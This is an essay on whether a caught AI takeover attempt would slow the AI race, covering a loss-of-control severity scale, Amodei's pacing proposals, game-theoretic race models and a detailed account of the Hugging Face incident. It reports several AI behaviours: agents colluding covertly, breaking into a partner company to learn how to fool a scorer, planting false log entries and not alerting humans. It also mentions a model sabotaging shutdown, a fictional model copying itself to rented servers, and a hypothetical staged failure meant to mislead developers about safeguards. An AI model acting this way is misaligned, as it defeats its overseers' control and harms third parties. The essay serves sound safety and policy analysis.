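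The attempt would most surprise sceptics, the people the warning most needs to reach, but they may also have the least idea what to make of it. Holly Elmore, in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, argues that people must already understand the significance of such an event for it to spur them into action. Only sceptics who already have some idea of what a takeover attempt would look like would meet this condition. Others might be more inclined to suspect a hoax or a strange bug than to change their minds about AI.

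The strongest reason to think a caught attempt would slow the race is that its cause would be clear. In Elmore's scenario, an AI kills patients in intensive care, but hospitals first blame power cuts and software updates, and much of the public has moved on before investigators find the real cause. In Marlow's scenario, the developer would catch the model in the act, so nobody would spend months looking for the cause. But people could still blame one company's carelessness and leave the rest of the industry alone.

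Backlash is the most uncertain part of this case. Some officials will want the model's skills for their own country. Developers could also propose more AI as the remedy, with some systems monitoring others. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* expects a similar move after an AI-assisted bioweapon, when companies might claim they have to rush ahead to build a better defence. That claim would be harder to make after a caught takeover attempt, because the companies would be asking people to trust the same kind of system that had just turned on its developer. Still, a monitoring product would let them respond without stopping development, and many customers and ministers would be relieved to hear of it.

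The last criterion, an available response, depends on work that people do before the attempt. *Preparing for a warning shot* says that almost no one is working on how to respond to a warning shot. But a developer will have a repair ready within days, and a minister who has to announce something that week may have no other option.

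## The case that the outcome depends on what is prepared beforehand

On the third view, a caught attempt opens a short period in which companies and governments will accept more restraint than usual. How much they accept depends on the plans, evidence standards and institutions that already exist. A minister who has a better option ready, for example, might take it. Someone who holds this view can agree that alarm fades and rivals keep pushing, as long as they think people can put lasting measures in place first.

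Preparation matters most when officials focus on a caught takeover attempt for long enough to adopt a plan but not to write one. Suppose it takes 20 weeks to write and adopt a rule, but only six to adopt a finished draft. If officials give the attempt their full attention for eight weeks, they can adopt a rule only if a draft already exists. In three weeks they couldn't adopt even a finished draft, and in a year they would have time to start from scratch.

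### A scale of severity

People would probably spend part of those weeks arguing about how serious the attempt was. According to Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers*, policymakers have to act without a shared, usable understanding of "loss of control". In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) try to settle the meaning in advance. They define it as a hypothetical state in which an AI system has strayed so far from its authorised limits that its operators can't prevent, contain or reverse the results.

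The paper's method, "indications and warning", comes from intelligence agencies. Analysts first list the behaviours that would signal a threat, then record each observed case. The list for AI has seven entries: scheming, deception, manipulation, self-preservation, acquiring resources without permission, pursuing a goal that only resembled the intended one during training, and gradual drift away from safe behaviour. For example, Palisade Research found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial trials, which counts as self-preservation. The paper also defines five warning levels above a baseline.

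| Level | What people have observed | Room to intervene |
|---|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No signs of loss of control in research, testing or real use | Normal operation |
| 1, low | Signs only in research or controlled tests | Established safety measures can still prevent escalation |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that point to the same behaviour | As at Level 1 |
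| 3, high | Incidents with a consistent pattern across different uses, or two or more of the behaviours in one system | The situation is serious, but people can still correct it |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more of the behaviours in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm | The ability to change course may start to break down |
| 5, emergency | Control mechanisms have fundamentally failed and there is harm at scale | Corrective measures don't work |

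The scale doesn't specify an action for each level, such as a pause in training at Level 3. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) says the aim is to help policymakers see when to "pause, take stock, and stage a calibrated intervention". It stresses the boundary between Levels 3 and 4, where it becomes doubtful that anyone can undo the damage. A government that adopted the scale would still have to decide what to do at each level, and would have to decide beforehand for the scale to save much time.

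Marlow, the invented model that copied itself to rented servers, would be hard to place on the scale. Its case was an isolated incident, which suggests Level 2. But Marlow also took resources without permission, tried to preserve itself and hid what it was doing, and three such behaviours in one case are a mark of Level 4. Its developer would have good reason to announce Level 2, and its critics Level 4. Even so, they would be arguing about how to apply an agreed scale, which is a narrower dispute than whether anything important has happened. The scale would help most if somebody other than the developer did the scoring.

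Somebody also has to notice the attempt. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) argues that AI companies quickly locked down their systems after agents broke out of tests that summer, but that the ability to detect loss of control hasn't kept up with what AI can do.

### Authority to order a stop

Gruetzemacher separates accidents, such as many AI systems interacting too fast for people to follow, from cases in which a system deliberately works against human control. For accidents, he recommends automatic circuit breakers, like the rules that halt share trading when prices plunge. Governments and companies could install these now with fairly little political difficulty. For deliberate attempts, he recommends increasingly strict measures, which more and more senior officials authorise and keep in place until checks confirm that the threat has gone. These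 are politically difficult to prepare. A caught takeover attempt is deliberate by definition, so the easier preparations mostly suit a different kind of incident.

Gruetzemacher also wants essential services to be able to cope with an emergency shutdown, because leaders are more likely to order one if they expect the harm to be manageable. His framework mainly covers incidents far worse than a caught attempt, but the same reasoning applies to milder measures. A health minister whose hospitals can run for a month without a particular model will find it easier to support withdrawing it.

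Some of the necessary institutions already exist. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares rules in several countries. California requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a policy for managing catastrophic risks, and to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The European Union's code of practice allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for serious cybersecurity breaches. China's emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, although its AI rules mostly target harmful content and ordinary security problems. Marlow hurt nobody, so California's 24-hour deadline might not apply to it. Even when officials learn of an attempt within a day, they still need the power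 to act on it.

The companies' own policies may not constrain them much. Their if-then commitments set out what a company will do if its models reach some dangerous capability. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) describes these commitments as often relatively vague and explicitly preliminary. He defends this because rigorous risk management could take decades to develop, and companies can improve a rough version in the meantime. That approach is reasonable, but it makes the commitments less reliable in an emergency, because if a company revises its policy all the time, another revision in the week after a caught attempt will not look unusual.

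### Amodei's argument for pacing

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed a way to prepare while development continues. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei worried that within 6–12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. He wanted every frontier developer to act as if the incident had happened to it.

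Amodei thinks calls to pause in 2023 made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour in later systems. Researchers can learn much more from current models, so he believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

His September plan has three steps. First, companies would let outside evaluators work among their staff, so that others can check whether they keep their promises. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime because laws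 take time to pass.

Amodei doesn't want a full stop. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". Authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, he argues, the technology has great benefits, and it is possible to build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out the five principles he wants in law:

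1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start to train a frontier model or use it internally, as well as when they release it, and they report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and regulators can block training, internal use or release if the risk is unacceptable.
3. Every frontier developer gives independent evaluators access similar to an employee's.
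4. Developers wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to advance the next generation. A qualified agency can extend the wait, and safety work is exempt.
5. Regulators can block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

He prefers such thresholds to caps on computing power, but doesn't propose values for them.

The fourth principle is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds its successor without human involvement. Suppose a new model lets researchers work twice as fast as the old one did. If they have to wait 90 days to use it, they spend those days doing work that would have taken 45 days with the new model, so the successor arrives 45 days late. If the new model speeds up research by only 10%, the same wait delays the successor by about eight days. The rule therefore has little effect while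 each model is a modest improvement on the last, and much more if progress begins to accelerate rapidly. The exemption could weaken the rule, since research on making a model follow instructions reliably also makes it more useful.

### Too slow to matter, or too slow to win

Many critics think pacing AI development is far too weak a response to the danger. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, replied that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", and he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to do so. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* also quotes Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI, who says that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from dramatically accelerating. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become, so approving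 models one by one could give companies official approval to continue dangerous work.

Zvi Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, supports much of the plan but calls Anthropic's idea of good safety practice "woefully inadequate". He thinks companies could game their risk assessments, that tests mean little unless a bad result has consequences, and that evaluators haven't received the full access developers promised. He also argues that if Amodei rejects a pause because China would get ahead, he should accept one that includes China. If Amodei would oppose even that, Mowshowitz wants him to say so and explain why he is confident that AI can be built safely.

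The proposed delay is easier to judge over several generations of models. Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, as an experiment. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares this to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström optimistically supposes that there will be six more generations of Claude once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would delay the last of them by at most 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days could add 12 to 18 months, roughly the extra time that Amodei hoped for in September. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), Amodei replies that Anthropic may lengthen its wait, and that even a short one keeps a new model from starting on its successor immediately.

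Other critics think Amodei would slow down the wrong people. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) scoffs at the idea that China would adopt the same speed limit. Amodei estimates that American frontier developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A cumulative delay of 12 to 18 months could erase that lead if China did not slow down, so the delays that would give the most time for safety are also the hardest to adopt alone.

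Amodei wants to slow China down by other means, including export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, limits on Chinese access to foreign data centres, and better protection against the theft and copying of American models. He also thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is even larger, and doubts that China would push the frontier very far by itself. If Chinese developers depend heavily on copying American models, slower progress at the frontier would slow them too.

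Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objects that established developers with large legal teams would write the rules and shut out newcomers. He adds that Amodei says nothing about who would control the regulators. Amodei would exempt smaller companies, let states pass stricter laws and keep developers liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that he also wants regulators to follow clear procedures when they block a model. The exemption protects a start-up that builds products on other companies' models, but not a challenger about to reach the frontier, which would face the full cost of compliance just as it began to compete.

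### Who does the preparing

It is hard to tell whether preparation makes developers more likely to pause or whether the developers who prepare are the ones who would have paused anyway. Suppose four out of ten developers would pause after a caught attempt with or without a plan, and only those four write plans. Every developer with a plan would then pause and none of the others would, even though the plans had no effect.

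Anthropic fits this pattern to some extent. In June, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that the company wanted AI developers, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown. That month, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei complained that political institutions move too slowly for AI and, in a passage quoted by Alex Amadori, asked for binding rules like those for aircraft. The attack on Hugging Face came in July, so it can't have created these views. It may have helped turn a request to prepare for a slowdown into a call to begin one, but Amodei's other reason, the faster progress since the summer, could have done the same.

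Preparation by willing companies could still influence reluctant ones. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that after Amodei's September essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment on outside evaluators. But Altman said OpenAI had already been discussing pacing for weeks, so he may not have needed much persuading.

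A company following a plan against its own wishes would be better evidence. California's law might eventually produce such a case, since it requires developers to follow the policies they publish, but developers also write those policies. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy the law and kept a separate policy of its own.

Even a company that campaigns for restraint may resist rules that would enforce it. Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at LawAI, agrees with many of Amodei's proposals but says Anthropic has lobbied for only one federal bill. The industry drafted that bill, which would override some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if catastrophic harm were imminent. Bullock suggests writing the strong bill that Amodei describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it, which he predicts it won't.

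## Would people agree on what the attempt showed?

Plans and draft laws are of little use if people can't agree that a takeover attempt has happened. A developer's logs record what an AI system did, but people have to infer why. Suppose the logs show that an AI agent (a model that can take a long series of actions by itself) used a stolen password during a test, entered another company's server, copied some files and left notes for other agents. At least four explanations of the agent's behavior would fit those logs.

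| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Response it invites |
|---|---|---|
| The agent was trying to gain power | It held on to its access when the task no longer needed it, hid from people, or prepared to survive a shutdown | Stop training and using similar models until someone understands the cause |
| The agent was chasing a test score by forbidden means | Its reasoning keeps returning to the score, and it drops whatever doesn't help | Change what training rewards, and watch the agents more closely |
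| Someone set up the test wrongly | The agent had no way to tell that the server was real or off limits | Fix the test |
| A person misused the agent | The instructions trace back to someone who wanted the files | Prosecute that person and restrict who can use the model |

An agent caught collecting passwords might be seeking control or trying to get a high score, and only the first would make this a takeover attempt. The two motives are hard to distinguish because passwords can help with both. The best evidence is probably what the agent does once the score is no longer at stake. Investigators could tell a copy of the agent that it has already passed and see whether it still tries to keep its access, although a copy that recognised the experiment might behave better than the original.

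More than one explanation can be true at once. If a badly configured test lets an agent escape while it is trying to raise its score, the developer can truthfully report the configuration error without mentioning what the agent did afterwards.

### What OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face

The best real case for comparing these explanations is the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent must use a known weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Some of the tasks were impossible.

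OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of the agents discovered a way to communicate and sent over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the attackers were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, obtained some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories.

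Hugging Face detected the intrusion, shut the agents out on 13 July and announced the incident on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July. Agents had by then gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. OpenAI connected this activity to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day and disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs much earlier. In late May, an internal team noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using an internal service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised against stopping the run as unnecessary. The agents' activity crashed the service on 4 July. OpenAI repaired it, fixed the weakness it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July, and the agents had a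 new message board the next day.

The responders had direct access to the evidence and no obvious reason to play it down to each other, but they still treated the agents' behaviour mainly as an infrastructure fault. That was the explanation they knew how to act on, and the leaders handling the July outage didn't realise how significant the messages were. The staff who first look at the logs of a real takeover attempt could easily make the same mistake.

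### What the agents were after

In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said the models had been "hyperfocused" on solving the test and had broken into Hugging Face to get the solutions. Five weeks later, Wijk and Cotra of METR, which assesses whether advanced AI systems could pose catastrophic risks, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research concluded that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. They found that the agents had worked out within hours how to generate the flag for any task, days before the attack. But the agents believed the scorer would read the record of their actions and fail them for cheating.

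The investigators used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The AI classified 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 in task solutions or the records of earlier attempts, 66 in shared infrastructure or credentials, and 21 in helping other agents. Most agents had several motives. For around 60% the main one was understanding the scorer, and for roughly 30% it was finding solutions or records. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications in detail. The agents were also wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version never checked how they had obtained the flag, so they could have submitted it and received full marks.

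All this mostly supports the second explanation, that the agents were pursuing a test score by forbidden means. OpenAI calls this reward hacking, which means getting a high score in ways the developers didn't intend. The agents became less interested in Hugging Face when they found little there about the scorer, but many of their runs also ended abruptly on 12 July, so nobody knows what they would have done next. Some agents sacrificed their own chances on the test, and even ended their runs early, to get information for the others. This would be strange if each agent were seeking power for itself, but less so if it were seeking power for the group.

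A badly configured test explains how the agents got out, but not why they carried on. Their instructions limited them to the specified weakness, and many recognised that Hugging Face was off limits. One reasoned that the attack was out of scope, but that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were taking part. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours beforehand, over 90% joined the attack. One refused because it considered the activity malicious. None alerted a human, and the investigators found only three to six that considered doing so. There is no sign that a person directed the attack, so human misuse isn't a good explanation either.

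The finding on motive is the best available, but it has serious limits. OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say the report notes every removal that was important to their conclusions. They spent six days at OpenAI and agreed not to examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

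There was also too much material for three people to read. Wijk and colleagues gave most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. These copies often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reviewing. For example, one agent disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as routine diagnostics, and the copy describing this didn't make clear that it was deceptive. The investigators couldn't rule out that the model had lied to them. About 7% of the records also contained false entries that the agents had planted. The ones the investigators found were small, obvious tests aimed at the scorer, but more careful falsification would have been harder to spot.

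### Same facts, different conclusions

Ajeya Cotra drew a much more alarming conclusion than the joint report did. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she wrote that, compared with the reward hacking known six months earlier, the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expected that within another six months agents would probably be able to run a hidden operation inside an AI company, from which they could recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to catch them. A reader suggested a simpler account, in which the agents were trying very hard to finish a task, and sending messages and hiding information helped them do it.

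Both could be right. The reader's account describes what the agents wanted in July, while Cotra worries about what similar agents could do if they were more capable and tried to fool people instead of a scorer. It's hard to know what "50%" measures, since nobody has a scale for progress towards a takeover. Still, the attack shows that agents don't need to want power to start gathering access and working together against their developer's wishes.

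The general public disagreed about more basic questions. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* collected dismissive replies posted on the social network Bluesky before the motive findings came out. Some called the attack a marketing stunt. Others said the only intent came from the prompt, or that the model was imitating the hacker stories and science fiction in its training data. The columnist answered that OpenAI had lost control of its models for days while they attacked a partner, and that if training on science fiction can make it come true, that is a reason to worry more.

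Security experts were suspicious too. Marcus Hutchins, quoted in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, considered OpenAI's disclosure a publicity announcement first and an admission of fault second. He also noted that hacking is a crime only if someone does it knowingly, a standard that is hard to apply when no person chose the target. People can doubt OpenAI's motives without denying the attack, since a company can lose control of a model and also enjoy the attention that the model's skill attracts.

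OpenAI itself described the attack in two ways on the same day. In a blog post, it called the attack a "warning shot" for the world. In its technical report, it called the agents' actions "unintended" and a "byproduct" of their attempts to solve the test. Both descriptions are defensible, but a minister who read only the technical report would have less reason to act.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that, according to METR, Anthropic's agents had also escaped test environments to cheat on tasks, and that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. When a company attributes unauthorised access to a misconfigured test, it gives other companies something useful to check. But this explanation also makes each incident look like a separate mistake by whoever set up the test, even if the same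 tendency in the models caused many of them.

### How far sceptics would move

People who agree about the facts may still disagree about the danger, because they start from different expectations. Imagine a sceptic who thinks there is a 1% chance that a model seeks power, and a worried colleague who puts it at 50%. They agree that the behaviour in the logs is ten times as likely if the model seeks power as if it doesn't. The colleague should now be 91% sure that it does, but the sceptic only 9%. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would bring the sceptic to about even odds. Two copies of one model behaving the same way wouldn't count as independent evidence.

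The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to find out what would bring the two sides together. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events. The concerned participants were all experts in the field, recommended by staff at the study's funder and members of the effective altruism community. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants read, debated and made forecasts. They looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would most change their estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe (extinction or a permanent collapse) by 2100.

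The debate hardly changed the sceptics' median estimate, which rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The best question for narrowing the disagreement was whether evaluators would find an AI that could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The researchers expected its answer to reduce the gap between the median pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The expected reduction averages over both possible answers, so finding such an AI could have a much larger effect.

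The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* says that the sceptics generally didn't find theoretical arguments persuasive but would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous abilities. Evidence of harmful power-seeking was among the things that would change their views most. This is encouraging for people who hope a caught attempt would bring a slowdown, provided that sceptics accept the attempt as power-seeking.

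A forum post on warning shots reports a more discouraging result from the same study. According to the post, the sceptics' estimate would rise only from 0.10% to 0.25% even after a series of escalating events that killed 100,000 people or caused more than $10 billion in damage. The institute's summary doesn't include these figures, so they need confirmation. If they are right, this much harm would move sceptics less than the discovery of a self-copying AI, which the post says would raise their estimate to 1%. One possible reason is that AI can cause a disaster through accident or misuse, without any aims of its own. A caught takeover attempt might therefore persuade sceptics even if it harmed no one.

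The concerned group would apparently lower its estimate after such a series of disasters, presumably because it expects the world to respond. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates during the study gave a similar reason, saying that policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release. The two groups' estimates could therefore move closer together even if the groups disagreed about what an event had shown.

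However, people can agree on what to do without agreeing on the numbers. One sceptic in the study said that the policy response to a 1% chance of most of humanity dying should be the same as to a 25% chance. The study also found that each group would learn a lot from seeing its own peers change their minds. A few respected sceptics who publicly accepted that an attempt was real could therefore persuade others who hadn't studied the logs. The study is small, though, and took place three years before the attack on Hugging Face, so it is only a rough guide to how sceptics would react now.

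### A staged failure

Some people who write about AI safety worry that a capable system might fail on purpose. For example, it could make a weak safeguard look strong by attempting a takeover whenever its instructions lack a certain warning but never when they include it, so that its developer trusts the warning to restrain much more capable models. Alternatively, a system that already had copies on outside servers might stage a clumsy attempt so that companies would halt their other training runs, leaving it with fewer rivals while it prepared the real attempt. People would have trouble recognising either trick, because the system could predict what they would conclude from the evidence.

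The possibility that a system got caught on purpose shouldn't count for much in deciding whether to respond. Being caught exposes the system to shutdown, retraining and a search of every machine it has used, which it could avoid by lying low. Getting caught on purpose also works only if the system can predict how companies and governments will react, which human experts can't do with any confidence. A system that could predict this well enough might not need to get caught.

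The possibility that an attempt was staged should count for more when the developer decides which safeguards to trust than when it decides whether to take the attempt seriously. A 5% chance of staging, for example, is far too low to justify ignoring the attempt, but it could be too high for the developer to rely on the safeguard that seemed to stop it, if the next failure might be irreversible. The sensible precautions are to search for other copies of the model before declaring the incident over and to test the safeguard on models that had no part in the attempt.

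### If only the developer knows

The public learned of the July attack because the agents broke into a company with its own security team. OpenAI's agents had been leaving each other messages since May and had crashed an internal service, but OpenAI didn't disclose this until after the attack. A takeover attempt that stayed inside the developer's network would have no outside victim to report it. Even if the model copied itself to rented servers abroad, as the fictional model Marlow did, the company renting them out might take it for an ordinary customer.

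A developer that keeps an attempt secret also decides how to explain it. It can settle on the most convenient explanation, such as a misconfigured test, without lying, because that explanation will often be partly true. Rival developers then can't learn from the attempt that their own models might do the same. Officials may not find out either, since a company that classifies the attempt as a testing error may conclude that it has nothing to report.

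Partial secrecy can be almost as damaging. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that two days after OpenAI admitted its involvement, its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions because the company was still investigating. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked for details of the hack so that others in the industry could study it. The full accounts came out on 26 August, 36 days after the disclosure. If officials give an event their full attention for eight weeks, they would have spent more than half of that time without good evidence about the agents' motives.

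Some delay is reasonable, because a careful investigation takes time and publishing the weaknesses the agents exploited would help other attackers until those weaknesses are fixed. But a developer can withhold the methods and still say early on what its agents did and what their goal appeared to be.

METR wants companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and let independent researchers study the most serious ones, or at least review the companies' own work. In a LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, one reader objected to the terms OpenAI had imposed. The reader wanted neutral investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the American agency that investigates plane crashes, with a law to compel companies if necessary.

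The July investigators' own account supports the case for giving outside investigators a legal right to see the logs, so that they don't need a company's invitation. The July investigators stand by their conclusions, but admit that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

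## Does a shared scare weaken the incentive to race?

Even if every developer agreed that a caught takeover attempt was real, each would still have to decide how to respond to its rivals. A company that pauses while a rival races may fall behind and still be harmed by what the rival builds. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, can show when a scare changes that decision. Whether it does depends largely on what each developer concludes about its own system and its rival's.

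### One game, four sets of beliefs

Two developers each choose to pause or race, without knowing what the other will do. If there is no catastrophe, a developer's payoff, in arbitrary units, is:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 60 | 10 |
| Race | 100 | 50 |

A catastrophe replaces these payoffs with −200 for both developers, whoever caused it. If the chance of a catastrophe is *r*, a choice is worth

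(1 − *r*) × payoff − *r* × 200.

When both pause, there is no risk and each gets 60. The other values depend on how dangerous the developers think racing is.

| Believed risk of catastrophe | If the rival pauses | If the rival races | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) 1% with one racer, 2% with two | Pause: 60. Race: 0.99 × 100 − 2 = 97 | Pause: 0.99 × 10 − 2 = 7.9. Race: 0.98 × 50 − 4 = 45 | Race |
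| (b) 25% with one racer or two | Pause: 60. Race: 0.75 × 100 − 50 = 25 | Pause: 0.75 × 10 − 50 = −42.5. Race: 0.75 × 50 − 50 = −12.5 | Do what the rival does |
| (c) 25% with one racer, 40% with two | Pause: 60. Race: 25 | Pause: −42.5. Race: 0.60 × 50 − 80 = −50 | Pause |
| (d) 1% if it races alone, 13% if both race, 25% if only the rival races | Pause: 60. Race: 97 | Pause: −42.5. Race: 0.87 × 50 − 26 = 17.5 | Race |

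Case (a), the situation before the attempt, is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 45 each, although they would get 60 each if neither raced.

In case (b), the attempt has convinced both developers that the usual way of building AI is dangerous. The case assumes that only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe, so a second racer adds no risk. Each developer now prefers to pause if its rival pauses and to race if its rival races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all take part. Compared with racing, pausing gains a developer 35 if its rival also pauses and loses it 30 if the rival races, so a developer should pause if it thinks its rival is more than 46% likely to do the same.

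The scare has to be quite large to get from (a) to (b). Racing alone remains better than a joint pause until the risk with one racer passes about 13%. Developers whose estimate of that risk rose from 1% to 10% after a caught attempt would be far more worried but would still race. The threshold falls if a catastrophe seems worse. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post by a philosophy teacher, calculates that a 10% risk is enough if losing control of AI is nine times as bad as winning the race is good, and a 1% risk is enough if it is 99 times as bad. One commenter objected that winning might be worth a great deal to the people in charge because advanced AI could save them from ageing and death. That would raise the threshold again.

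A patch could also undo the effect. If the developers believed it had cut the risk from 25% to 5%, racing alone would be worth 85, and they would be back in a prisoner's dilemma. In the game, they would be right to race only if the patch had really made the next system that safe.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, find the same switch in a model of two countries. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can substitute for people in most or all economic and military thinking tasks. Each country develops it at a normal or an accelerated pace, and acceleration by either one imposes a cost *c* on both. The gain from accelerating alone is

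(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*),

where *A* is the value of getting AGI first, *B* the value of getting it second, and *x* the slower country's chance of still coming first. For example, if being first is worth 100 more than being second and the slower country has a 20% chance, accelerating gains 30. Mutual restraint becomes stable once *c* exceeds 30. The model assumes that the danger is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, and that both countries see it in the same way. Abraham and colleagues list these among its limitations, and cases (c) and (d) drop them one at a time.

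Case (c) assumes that the loser's system can cause a catastrophe too. This is reasonable if the danger is a model escaping from a company's network, which can happen before anyone has won. Two independent systems with a 25% risk each have a combined risk of about 44%, which is above the 37% threshold where pausing becomes the better response to a rival who is racing. In the comments on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, the post's author agrees that pausing can be the only stable outcome if a loser's AI is dangerous. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise suggests that adding cumulative risks to a race model could create the conditions for cooperation.

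However, case (c) holds only if a catastrophe destroys whatever the developers had won. If the winner kept its prize and lost only 200, a developer facing a racing rival would get −30 from racing and −40 from pausing, so each would again need assurance that the other would pause. A company that expects to survive a disaster with its lead intact has less reason to pause.

In case (d), each developer thinks the attempt shows that its rival is dangerous. It puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% if its own system wins and 25% if its rival's does. If both race, each is equally likely to win, so the developer sees a 13% risk, the midpoint. Joining a race that its rival is already running therefore seems to cut the risk almost in half, and a developer could do so out of concern for safety. But the two developers can't both be right about whose system is more dangerous. If each system really carries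 a 25% risk, each developer expects 17.5 from the race but actually gets −12.5.

A first caught attempt would probably push rivals towards (d), because they could easily blame the developer responsible. They would reach (b) only with good evidence of a common cause, and (c) only with evidence that each extra racer adds danger.

Developers' choices can also affect what their rivals believe. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that anyone who races makes opponents think they have to race too, so expecting a race can help cause one. The paper's payoff matrix implies, with some uncertainty, that racing is the better choice only if the opponent races, as in case (b). In mid-2025, the paper found signs that governments were not yet in an all-out race, such as their fairly low investment in the most advanced AI and the movement of talent between countries. A visible pause after a caught attempt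 could therefore reassure a rival as well as give it a chance to catch up.

### Why a worse disaster may not deter anyone

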